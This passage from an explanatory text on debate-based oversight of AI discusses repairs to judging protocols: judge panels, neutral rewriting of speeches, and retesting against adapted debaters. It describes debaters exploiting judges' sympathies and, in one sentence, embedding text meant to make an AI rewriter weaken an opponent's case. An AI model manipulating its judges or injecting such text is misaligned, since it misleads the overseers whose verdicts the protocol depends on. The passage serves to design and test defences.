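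A debater facing three judges needs only two votes, so it will look for appeals likely to work on most people, such as sympathy for a sick child. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued assigned statements and weren't trained against panels, so the results describe average debates, not the worst a panel might face. A designer should recruit judges with different initial sympathies, train the debaters against whole panels, and check whether the improvement justifies paying three times as many judges.

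### Rewriting speeches in neutral language

A designer can change what judges read instead of how they decide. A person or an AI model could restate each speech in plain, calm language, leaving out insults, capitals and vivid descriptions of suffering. The judge would then see the same claims with less to provoke anger.

Liu's study provides the closest evidence that this can change verdicts. Judges considered the case of a kidnapped businessman who had killed an innocent person to save himself and his nephew. Of those who read the arguments in ordinary language, 27 of 39 (69%) convicted him, compared with 19 of 43 (44%) of those who read the same content in formal legal language. The experiment shows that sober language can favour one side, but it can't show that formal wording led to better verdicts, because lawyers disagree about such cases.

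Rewriting also leaves many tactics untouched because, like a word limit, it controls the form of a speech more easily than its choice of facts. A misleading figure for two sites is still misleading in calm prose, and a general principle such as "no life has a price" can persuade without vivid language.

The larger problem is that rewriting may remove moral information. The family might say that the hospital betrayed them by breaking its promise of treatment, and a careless rewrite could reduce this to a change in the treatment plan. Even a careful rewrite loses some of the complaint's force, and the strength of people's anger can help a judge understand how serious a wrong was. This loss hardly matters when the judge is deciding whether deaths fell, but it can matter a great deal when the judge is choosing between the child and the programme.

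Debaters would also adapt to the person or model that rewrites their speeches. They could convey outrage through their choice of facts, or include text meant to make an AI rewriter weaken the opponent's case. One precaution is to rewrite each speech separately and let the debater who gave it check the result and restore missing facts, but not the original wording. This adds a step to every exchange and gives the debaters something new to dispute.

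A test should compare original and rewritten speeches by angry debaters, half of whom tell the truth about the trial. Judges would say what the trial found and whether the hospital had broken a promise. Suppose rewriting lowered the error rate about the trial from 38% to 31%, but also lowered the share of judges who knew about the promise from 90% to 65%. The designer could then use the rewritten speeches only for the factual question and have different judges read the originals to make the moral choice.

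### Testing the repaired protocol

Every repair creates a new protocol, so the designer must test again with debaters that know about the repair. Having judges write their reasons might work well against the speeches that defeated the original protocol, but much less well once debaters have practised against judges who do this. Barnes and colleagues also retested their debate formats after changing the rules.

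The designer can still use the old speeches to check that the repair works against the attack that prompted it, and to find new faults. A panel, for example, might stop one tactic but make an older one more effective if its members talk to each other. Repairs can also interfere with each other. For instance, neutral rewriting might remove the promise that a checklist asks judges to consider. Adding repairs one at a time makes such problems easier to trace, but the designer still has to test the final combination.

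Trying many repairs also increases the risk of choosing one that only seemed to work. If six repairs do nothing and the designer tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to make a difference is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%,

assuming the tests are independent. The designer should therefore test the most promising repair again with new cases and new judges, against debaters that have had time to adapt to it. If error is no lower than it was before the repair, the hospital should leave the repair out, even if it worked perfectly against the old speeches.
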